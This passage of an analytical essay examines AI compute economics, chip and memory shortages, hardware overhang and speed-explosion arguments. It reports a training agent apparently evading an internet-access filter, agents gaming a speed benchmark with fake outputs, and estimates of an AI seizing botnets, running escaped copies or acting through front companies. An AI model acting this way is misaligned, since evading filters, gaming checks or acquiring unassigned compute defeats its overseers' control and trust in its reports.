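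The fast tiers of 2026 offer that choice, and they suggest that no single exponent fits everyone. If α were 3 for every customer, a token at 2.5 times the speed would be worth almost 16 times as much for only twice the price, and everyone would choose fast mode. Even an α just above 0.8 would justify the price. Yet standard speed is the default at both companies, and OpenAI sells half-price tiers to customers who will accept slower service. Many customers evidently put little value on speed, probably because they run agents in the background. Those with a person waiting may well value it as highly as Erdil estimated.

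### What a budget buys

In his comparison of chip generations, Erdil prices an H100 at $2.10 per hour. He took the lowest long-term rate he could find at one cloud provider and subtracted a third for assumed markup. At the $2 per hour he uses elsewhere, one chip costs $17,520 per year and a server of eight costs about $140,000 per year. A university department or a small start-up could afford a few such servers.

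The next table shows how many copies of an AI system could generate text around the clock for $1 million a year. The first two rows use the settings for Llama 3.1 405B from Erdil's fuller model, and the others use OpenAI's prices for output tokens.

| Use of $1 million a year | Copies | Tokens per second per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rent 56 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, shared | 406 | 61 |
| Rent 48 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, one copy | 1 | 122 |
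| Buy GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 29 | 54 |
| Buy GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 6 | 135 |

Renting looks much cheaper per copy, but Llama 3.1 is a far weaker model from 2024, and the figure of 406 assumes the university always has work for every copy. The table also leaves out the cost of staff to run the rented chips and the price of input tokens, which agents use in large numbers. A customer can't rent H100s and run GPT-5.6 Sol on them, because OpenAI keeps the weights private. Buyers of the leading commercial models can therefore get only the speeds the developers choose to sell.

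Buying as much speed as the developers do takes far more money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Not all of this pays for AI chips. A smaller state that spent $1 billion a year could rent about 57,000 H100s, but that is only 0.14% of what the four companies planned to spend.

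Large buyers also have first claim on specialised hardware. OpenAI has a multi-year, $20 billion contract with Cerebras, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). The state's $1 billion would cover a twentieth of that contract. At the end of September 2026, Cerebras had $26.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver, most of it for OpenAI, and expected revenue of less than $1 billion for the year, so a new customer would join a long queue. Microsoft has since signed a contract for Cerebras's cloud service, and Oracle plans to run Cerebras hardware in its own data centres from 2027, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026).

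### When money isn't enough

OpenAI chose the first Ultrafast customers. On its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, it asks companies to describe their workload, expected usage and current provider, and says it will judge them on "workload fit and availability". A company that could pay would still have to wait if it had the wrong kind of work or applied when capacity was short.

Three months later, in November, Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman told analysts that his company still couldn't support a broad rollout of Ultrafast. Demand far exceeded capacity, which led to limits on usage, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026).

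OpenAI also decides which chips Ultrafast runs on. It now offers Ultrafast for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the GPT-6.1 Sol version would run on Nvidia GPUs instead of Cerebras wafers, according to *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week* (2026), a news report carried in Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by calling Cerebras "a close partner". If SemiAnalysis is right, customers who ask for Ultrafast get different hardware depending on the model they choose.

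Providers also ration speed on their ordinary fast tiers, though less visibly. Anthropic sets a separate limit on fast tokens per minute and returns an error when a customer exceeds it or when capacity runs out. To get fast mode for Claude Opus 5, customers have to ask an account manager or join a waiting list.

OpenAI may move some fast requests to standard speed, at the standard price, if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Its rule of thumb is that a customer who has reached a million input tokens per minute should add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing to ten million takes about an hour and a half. A company that suddenly needs many fast copies, for example during an outage, might not get them in time.

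Someone inside the customer's organisation usually has to agree as well. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, fast mode in Claude Code is off until an account owner enables it. Fast tokens draw on a separate balance of usage credits, even if the company hasn't used up its subscription. When the credits run out, Claude Code returns to standard speed. Administrators can also make every session start with fast mode off, which Anthropic suggests for controlling costs where people run several sessions at once.

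### The system's own part in the decision

The AI system itself does not normally control any of this. The customer's software sets the speed with each request, within the developer's limits. Unlike Sotala's digital mind, which could upgrade the computer it ran on, a model behind a paid service runs on whatever chips its developer assigns to that service tier.

An AI system can have some influence over how many copies of it run. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies that the main one starts and directs. The customer still pays for them and can limit or stop them.

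A system can also help make itself faster without deciding how the gain is used. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level programs that run it, in a process led by people. This work helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and experiments that Sol designed and ran made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI chose to use the savings from these and other improvements to cut the price of two smaller models, Luna and Terra, and to make Fast mode quicker for Sol, but it left Sol's price unchanged.

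Owners can also take away speed they have granted. Anthropic removed fast mode for Claude Opus 4.7 on 24 July 2026, a month after announcing the change, and scheduled the same change for Opus 4.8 on 30 November. The Opus 4.7 model itself did not change and remained available at standard speed, but copies that had used fast mode now ran at as little as 40% of their former speed.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, saying it would pause tool-using inference, along with other training and evaluation, for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent in a training run that had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI could stop the work because it controlled the computers.

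### Would a new AI find spare chips waiting?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes one way that better access to hardware could quickly make an AI much more capable. If chips become plentiful before anyone writes the software for a highly capable AI, the new system could move from a modest computer to a very large one almost at once. This stock of available chips is called a hardware overhang.

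The less hardware the developer used before, the larger the jump. A team that built its system on 1% of the chips it could get could increase its hardware a hundredfold. Most of the gain would come from running more copies, since extra chips speed up a single copy only up to a point.

Critics reply that no developer would leave so much hardware unused. A system would show promise long before it became highly capable, and its developer would then want to run it on as many chips as money could buy. By the time it reached human level, it would already be using close to that many. Testing and tuning it would be slow because each trial would use much of the available hardware, and further growth would have to wait for new chips.

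Current spending supports the critics. The four largest buyers planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year, and Feldman told analysts that he saw "compute shortages" ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic turn away or slow down customers who are ready to pay for speed, which they would have little reason to do if they had suitable chips idle. A large reserve would also be unusual given how fast the world's computing capacity is growing. Epoch AI puts that growth at 2.6 times in a year, and at that rate a developer would have to fall about two and a half years behind to have ten times as many chips available as it was using.

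Most of the world's chips belong to companies with other uses for them, often under contracts that run for years, though the argument also tends to treat them as one pool that a new AI could draw on. A developer with a breakthrough could outbid other customers for some of this capacity, but it would need time to negotiate and move its model to unfamiliar hardware.

A milder form of the overhang exists even though developers buy all the chips they can. Training a large model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 is based on this. But the developer would have to delay its next training run to use all of those chips for copies.

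Better software also frees capacity on chips already in use. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. If the chip time per task fell as much as the cost, the same hardware could do about 17 times as much work at that earlier level. But these are the company's own figures, and prices may fall for reasons other than reduced chip time. Such gains also don't leave idle chips for a new flagship model, because customers and researchers tend to use the capacity as it becomes free.

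A long pause in development could strengthen Bostrom's side of the argument. If developers stopped training new models for a year but companies kept installing chips at the present rate, there would be 2.6 times as much computing capacity when the next system arrived. The share that system could use would depend on how much existing models were already using and whether its owner could buy the rest.

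## How supply limits upgrades, and whether AI could loosen the limits

Even an owner with the money and authority to upgrade depends on chipmakers, which in late 2026 are short of capacity at almost every stage of production. The shortage limits the number of copies far more than the speed of each one. By Erdil's simple formula, a copy of Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 H100s, which even a small company can rent. A million copies of the larger Llama 3.1 405B, at the setting Erdil expects commercial providers to choose, would need about 138,000 H100s. The shortage affects serial speed mainly by delaying access to the newest chips, which are the hardest to get.

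### From silicon to a finished accelerator

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for most leading accelerators. In 2026, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have been moving new designs to its N3, or 3-nanometre, manufacturing process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's forecast that TSMC would run N3 at over 100% of its effective capacity in the second half of 2026. AI chips take just under 60% of N3 output this year, and SemiAnalysis expects that share to reach 86% in 2027.

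Phone-makers are giving up part of their share of N3 wafers because high memory prices have weakened phone sales. SemiAnalysis calculates that switching a quarter of the N3 wafers now used for phones to Nvidia's Rubin GPUs could yield about 700,000 more of them. It still expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years, because the company must first build and equip new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple held most of TSMC's advanced capacity, though Amazon had recently increased its share of N3.

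Most accelerators also need HBM, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with the next generation, HBM4. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production, and Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at about 57%. In March the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand, and that adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years.

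In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for memory supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed his company's capacity even after 2030, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices*. In August he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030. By October, SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

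New plants will help only slowly. Samsung expects to open one in Pyeongtaek by 2028, and Micron expects no output from its planned HBM plant in Hiroshima before 2028. SK Hynix plans to start volume production in Indiana in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). But the Indiana plant will make HBM from memory wafers produced in Korea, as 황 (2026) reports in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어"*, so it won't increase the wafer supply. South Korea's government wants to double the country's memory capacity within five years, or by about 15% a year. The world's computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year.

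The next step, packaging, joins the processor to its HBM. TSMC's method is CoWoS, which sets both on a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. In July its chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Estimates of that capacity vary:

- Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027.
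- Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.
- TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* passes on unconfirmed Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.

How much chips must improve to keep computing capacity growing 2.6-fold a year depends on the estimate. On the first, packaging expands 2.1-fold in a year, so chips would need to deliver only about 20% more computing power per packaged wafer. On the last, packaging grows by about 40% a year, so each wafer would need to deliver over 80% more every year.

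Packaging is easier to expand than memory. According to Chen, equipment arrives seven to nine months after it is ordered. Outside firms such as ASE and Amkor are also taking work that TSMC doesn't have the capacity for. Intel offers an alternative, EMIB-T, whose capacity Taiwanese analysts estimate at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, less than a tenth of TSMC's target. Finished packages then need testing, and longer tests mean each machine can test fewer chips per day. Testing reportedly takes three to four times as long for Blackwell as for the H100's generation, and could take seven times as long for Rubin.

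### From delivery to use

A finished accelerator has to be connected to a network before it can help run a large model. Nvidia and Broadcom supply many of the switches that connect accelerators, and TSMC makes the processors in those switches. A shortage of advanced wafers can therefore delay the network as well as the accelerators.

Buildings and electricity take longer. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was now a lack of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than the supply of chips. Texas has since paused its grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause can leave owners with idle chips, or push them to build elsewhere or generate power on site.

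### Which shortage binds

An accelerator needs a processor, memory, packaging and electricity, so the scarcest of these limits how many accelerators can run. These inputs differ most in how long it takes to expand their supply.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | at least two years to catch up with demand |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | four to five years for new wafer capacity |
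| Packaging | TSMC, with Intel, ASE and Amkor | seven to nine months for equipment |
| Buildings | data-centre developers | two to three years |
| Transmission lines | grid companies | four to eight years |

Memory is probably the tightest limit on how many accelerators companies can make in 2027. Kwak's largest customers are acting as if they believe his prediction of a shortage, though he has an interest in making it, since it supports his prices and encourages customers to sign long contracts. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory agreements.

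Others expect the memory shortage to end sooner or doubt that demand will last. The bank UBS expects the shortage to last until at least the second quarter of 2028, two and a half years before Kwak's date. SK Hynix's shares lost more than half their value between mid-year and late October, as investors worried about delays in data-centre construction and a slowdown in AI spending. TechCentral also mentions reports that Meta wanted to sell spare AI computing capacity, which would suggest that not every large buyer is short of chips.

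Power is harder to rank as a limit because its availability varies by place. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 21% in one quarter, which suggests that a lack of power is not stopping most buyers. Nvidia also says its largest customers put their first Vera Rubin systems to work within about a month, so at least those machines did not wait long for electricity. Power could still be the tighter limit for a company without sites ready, as Nadella found.

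### Trading memory for silicon

SRAM chips such as those from Cerebras avoid the HBM shortage by keeping the weights on the processor. But SRAM normally uses six transistors per bit, while the memory in HBM uses one transistor and a capacitor. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 70B fits in the memory of one Rubin GPU but needs two Cerebras wafers, which total about 92,000 square millimetres. If the GPU has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each, the Cerebras system uses nearly 60 times as much processor silicon to hold the model, though it also runs each copy faster.

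This moves demand from memory factories to processor factories, which are also short of capacity. Cerebras partly avoids the shortage by using an older 5-nanometre process, so its wafers don't compete directly for N3 capacity. An owner could use such chips to speed up a few important copies of an AI system, but moving every copy to them would take far more silicon.

### The speed explosion argument

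If AI systems could design better chips, they might help remove the limits on their own speed. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff modelled how machines might accelerate research in this way in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), and found that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which assumes that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI systems with human abilities take over, the first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

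In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished this "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion, in which each system designs a more intelligent successor. Either could happen without the other.

The argument assumes that the whole cycle consists of thinking. But a chip-maker also has to fabricate each new design, and faster designers don't make the factory's machines run faster. Suppose that designing a chip takes 24 months at first and fabricating it takes 6, and that each new chip doubles the designers' speed, halving the next design time.

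| Round | Designers' speed | Design (months) | Fabrication (months) | Cycle (months) | Total elapsed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 69 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 76.5 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.75 | 6 | 6.75 | 83.25 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.05 | 6 | 6.05 | 108 |

Round n takes 24/2^(n−1) + 6 months, so the time per round approaches 6 months as n grows. If fabrication took no time, infinitely many rounds would fit into 48 months. Because it adds 6 months to each round, only two rounds are complete by then, and the AI runs four times as fast as at the start.

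If fabrication takes a fixed amount of time, speed no longer reaches infinity, but it can still grow very fast. In the later rounds, it doubles about every six months. Starting several designs at once would make new chips appear more often, but designers couldn't use the extra speed of chips that were still being made.

The more doubtful assumption is that serial speed doubles in every round. Erdil calculates that the last two generations of Nvidia GPU raised the top speed of Llama 3 70B by 26% and 15%. With a gain of 25% per round, six rounds take more than ten years and make the designers only 3.8 times as fast. Growth in speed then approaches 56% a year. If a new chip needs a new factory, fabrication time in the example rises from six months to several years. At four and a half years per round, doubling speed each round would still be slower than the two-year doubling Yudkowsky started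 with.

### What AI has done for chips so far

AI systems already do some chip design, though the evidence is for single steps, not the whole process. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that Google's system could place the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google used the method for its TPUs. But in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found that older methods often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the test had left out the pre-training their method relies on.

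A later Google system, AlphaEvolve, writes and tests many versions of a program and keeps the best. Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. It also made one of the low-level programs used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the program took only about 5% of the training time, so Amdahl's law again limited the overall gain.

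Software gains arrive sooner than hardware gains because nothing has to be manufactured. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has already made its own serving programs more efficient, in work led by people. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) tested how well agents do this kind of work alone. Each agent had two hours and one H100 to make a small open model, Mistral 7B, run faster without losing more than 5% of its accuracy. The paper tested 15 combinations of model and settings on four tasks, with models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Scores measured speed relative to a simple, unoptimised program.

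The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved an average speed-up of 8.1 times. The standard serving program vLLM achieved 4.1 times without tuning, and a conventional search program that tried different vLLM settings reached 11.5 times in the same two hours. The agents could identify most of the useful methods but seldom tested them. The median agent tried only one set of non-default settings, and several found a good configuration but did not keep it.

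One of the tasks measured serial speed directly, with a single copy writing long answers. The unoptimised program took 41 milliseconds per token, or 24 tokens per second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut this to 3.4 milliseconds, or about 290 tokens per second, and the search program reached about 370.

The benchmark also tested whether GPT-5.4's skill carried over to an older chip, the A100. It did the same four tasks there, and its speed-ups were smaller on three of them.

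| Task | Speed-up on H100 | Speed-up on A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Time per later token, one copy | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Requests completed per second | 25.8 | 8.4 |
| Balance of all three | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The rise on the second task is unreliable because only one of three attempts on the A100 produced a valid speed-up. Failed attempts count as no speed-up, and they were more common on the A100, which explains part of the decline on the other tasks. The agent may also have relied on 8-bit methods that the A100's arithmetic units don't support. For an owner who can't get new chips, an agent may not make up the difference on old ones. However, the agents date from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

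Some agents raised their measured speed without making the model faster. One submitted a server that appeared to write 118 million tokens per second, far beyond what the chip could do. Two others immediately sent a meaningless first character, which stopped the clock before the model had read the prompt. The benchmark's checks caught these cases. Without such checks, a company that let agents tune its systems could believe they were faster when its users were waiting as long as before.

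### Three kinds of feedback

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chips and the factories that make them. In the worked example's terms, each has a different fixed delay. New software can run on existing chips almost at once. A new chip design takes months to fabricate in an existing factory. Expanding production takes years, because it requires building factories and installing their machines.

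In the current shortages, a better chip design can get more computing power out of each wafer that TSMC makes, but it doesn't give SK Hynix more wafers for memory. That requires more production, and to help with it, AI would have to speed up construction and equipment manufacturing, not just research. Robots might eventually help with this work, but they would also have to be built.

Feedback is therefore most likely to start with software. Better software could raise serial speed directly, for instance by removing delays between chips, and could make a model more capable at the same speed. But AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, so software research also needs chips.

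### Can research effort replace computing power?

Economists treat this as a question about substitution. If a laboratory had far more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments, how much faster would it progress? A common formula for output that depends on two inputs gives

progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computing power for experiments and L is research effort, both set to 1 at the start, and the two count equally. The number ρ determines how well one can replace the other. Economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At low values of σ, each input is nearly useless without more of the other. At high values, plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

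The table shows what the formula implies if research effort grows while computing power stays fixed. The middle column is for a thousandfold increase in effort, and the last is for an unlimited increase.

| Elasticity (σ) | Progress with 1,000 times the effort | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
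| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

Small differences in σ determine whether a shortage of chips would stop software feedback or only slow it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from records of four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, research effort can replace computing power quite easily. When they accounted for experiments on leading models growing with the models, they found the opposite. It is hard to tell from these records which model is right, because they cover so few companies and both inputs grew so much at the same time.

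Davidson and others who expect a weak bottleneck consider low values of σ implausible for AI research, because at σ = 0.5 even an unlimited number of researchers, however fast and able, could at most double the rate of progress. They expect such researchers to learn much more from small experiments, but sceptics reply that some discoveries show up only in large models.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

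The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of these routes would lead to an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he rejects the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that a claim about such unusual growth needs strong evidence and that its defenders haven't supplied it. He thinks weaker claims about AI's effect on the economy do deserve serious consideration.

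Part of his case is that bottlenecks limit self-improvement. He applies the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, with mining materials, supplying energy and building factories among the slow parts. The memory shortage is an example of such a bottleneck. But bottlenecks can ease, and TSMC expects to roughly double its packaging capacity in a year. Designers can also sometimes avoid a scarce part, as the makers of SRAM chips do by not using HBM.

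Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His main example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to maintain that pace rose eighteenfold. He notes that transistors were nearing the size of atoms and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars.

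The same figures can also support the other side. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, or roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. If research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors, as it might if AI running on those chips did the research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include declining research productivity. But semiconductor research also needs laboratories and test wafers, so faster chips alone would not have raised total effort that much.

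He replies to arguments from hardware that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. However, the strength of this evidence depends on the scale used to measure performance. On the Elo scale for chess, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

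Thorstad's criticism of specific arguments for an intelligence explosion is harder to answer. Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing its successor, citing how much more Alan Turing's designs achieved than an average person's would have. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the pattern would continue through many generations of AI systems.

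In Bostrom's version, the rate of improvement equals the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. He obtained explosive growth by assuming that improvement becomes easier as systems become more capable, and he cited Moore's law as a case where roughly constant effort had produced steady doubling. But that effort increased eighteenfold, so the history of chips doesn't support the idea that each improvement makes the next one easier.

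## Whether an AI system could obtain computing power for itself

To get access to chips its owner had not assigned to it, an AI system would need money to rent them or credentials for an account that already had access. It would also need a provider willing to serve it and a copy of its own weights. The chips would have to be close enough together to run a large model at a useful speed.

Which of these is hardest to get depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open models were only four to eight months behind the best private ones in 2025, and users can remove the open models' safeguards quickly and cheaply.

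A copy of a private model could still buy tokens from its own developer if it had money and an account. At OpenAI's standard price, the output tokens for one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol writing continuously cost about $93 a day. But OpenAI would keep control of the chips and could close the account at any time.

### Sotala's 12,000 copies

In his 2012 paper, Sotala considered a digital mind that took over other people's computers. Criminals already did this with botnets, networks of computers running their malicious software. He assumed that the mind could capture no more computers than the most successful criminals of the time, and estimated that it could make 12,000 copies of itself. His figures lead to that number as follows:

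1. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science, reached about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 290,000 computers, or 3.4 billion each.
2. Sotala assumed that future home computers would be a hundred times as powerful, which gives about 340 billion operations per second each.
3. The largest botnet estimate he cited was 350,000 computers, which together would do about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
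4. If one mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, that is enough for about 12,000 minds.

Sotala called the estimate relatively conservative, but it depends heavily on the size of the botnet. He cited a study finding that botnets rarely had more than a few thousand working members. With 3,000 computers, the same calculation gives about 100 copies.

Each copy would be spread across about 29 computers, and the estimate leaves out both memory and the time the computers would need to exchange results. For today's language models, both matter more than operations per second. A good gaming card now does well over a hundred times as many operations per second as Sotala assumed for a whole computer, but its memory holds only a small part of a large model.

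DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up 671 GB at one byte per weight. Thirty computers with 24 GB cards could hold it, with a little room for the key-value caches. If all 350,000 computers had such cards, they could form about 12,000 such groups, which happens to match Sotala's number. If only one in twenty had them, there would be about 580 groups.

These groups would be slow. Suppose each computer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, and a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel between two homes. Thirty messages per token would then take 0.6 seconds, limiting a copy to about 1.7 tokens per second. A job of 30,000 tokens would take five hours, compared with nine minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed. Speculative decoding could raise the speed to about 6 tokens per second if the large model accepted 80% of the guesses. Splitting every layer across the computers, as data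 centres often do, would be even slower, because each layer would have to wait at least twice for data to cross the internet.

The delay slows each copy much more than it reduces the number of copies that can run, because the computers can work on tokens for other copies while one waits for a message. Home computers are also unreliable. If each one is on 95% of the time, all thirty are on only about 21% of the time, so a group would need spare computers to keep running.

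### Whether slow copies would matter

In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the engineer who sketched a chip with a circuit for every weight argued that escaped models would be "so slow as to be effectively dead". They would have to run on whatever hardware they could find, while people could run their own AI systems on purpose-built chips and use them to hunt the escaped models down. The engineer thought no escaped model, however clever its design, could overcome a millionfold disadvantage in computing power.

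Another commenter replied that this assumes the defenders would have AI systems capable enough to understand what the escaped model was doing, free enough to act against it, and reliably on the side of humans. The commenter added that the escaped model might find a more efficient algorithm or adapt its software to older chips. The engineer answered that having to work on old chips would restrict the search for better algorithms and might rule out the largest gains.

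For now, the hardware gap is far smaller than the engineer imagined. In Erdil's fuller model, eight rented H100s run 58 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at once, each at 61 tokens per second. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier runs at up to 750 tokens per second, about 12 times as fast. A copy on rented chips would therefore be slower than the fastest commercial service, but about as fast as an ordinary one. The engineer's argument applies better to copies scattered across home computers, which would be over a hundred times slower than Ultrafast even with good gaming cards.

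### What an AI would have to earn

Renting a server avoids the delays of sending data between homes, because its eight chips have fast links. At Erdil's figure of $2 per chip per hour, eight H100s cost $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year. An AI system that paid its own rent would have to earn at least that much after its other expenses.

The actual price is now higher. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%, and linked the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, demand for open models, and demand from newly funded AI companies. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for early November of $3.92 per hour on demand and $3.26 per hour for customers who commit in advance. Amazon's cloud service charges $5.97 per hour for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated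 October 2026).

| Price used | Per H100 per hour | Eight H100s per day | Eight H100s per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's assumption | $2.00 | $384 | $140,000 |
| Median, reserved | $3.26 | $626 | $228,000 |
| Median, on demand | $3.92 | $753 | $275,000 |
| Amazon, prepaid | $5.97 | $1,146 | $418,000 |

The largest open models cost more to run than this. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is too little to hold DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight. A customer also has to find available chips. Sarı found that cloud providers marked 30% of their H100 listings as available, though many listings give no stock status and the figure doesn't count physical chips.

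The on-demand price, divided among 58 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, is only about $13 per copy per day. To earn that, the copies would have to compete with every company that runs the same model. Together they could write about 306 million tokens a day, so they would need about $2.50 per million tokens to cover the rent, even if they were never idle. A company with its own chips or a long contract could charge less. To make a profit, the copies would need to do something customers couldn't get more cheaply by running the model themselves.

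Sotala, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, describes how such competition lowers wages. Making another copy of a digital worker is profitable as long as the copy earns more than its hardware costs, so owners keep adding copies until the wage falls to that cost. Hanson expected the copies to be poor individually but to control great wealth as a group. A wage that low would be a serious obstacle for an AI system trying to buy its own chips, because it would have nothing left over for expansion.

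Sotala noted that if an AI belonged to a company, the money it earned would belong to the company too, and suggested that the AI might try to set up a front company to act through. Otherwise it would need a person or an existing company to sign contracts for it.

### AI agents that run shops

A few experiments have tested whether AI agents can make money in ordinary business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it sold them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price.

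The second phase went better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, along with new software that included a system for tracking customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Since the models and the software changed together, it is hard to tell which helped more. The shops also served Anthropic's own staff, who were unusually eager to trick the agent but also to buy from it.

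Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, choosing the products and setting their prices. Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate credit card and $100,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

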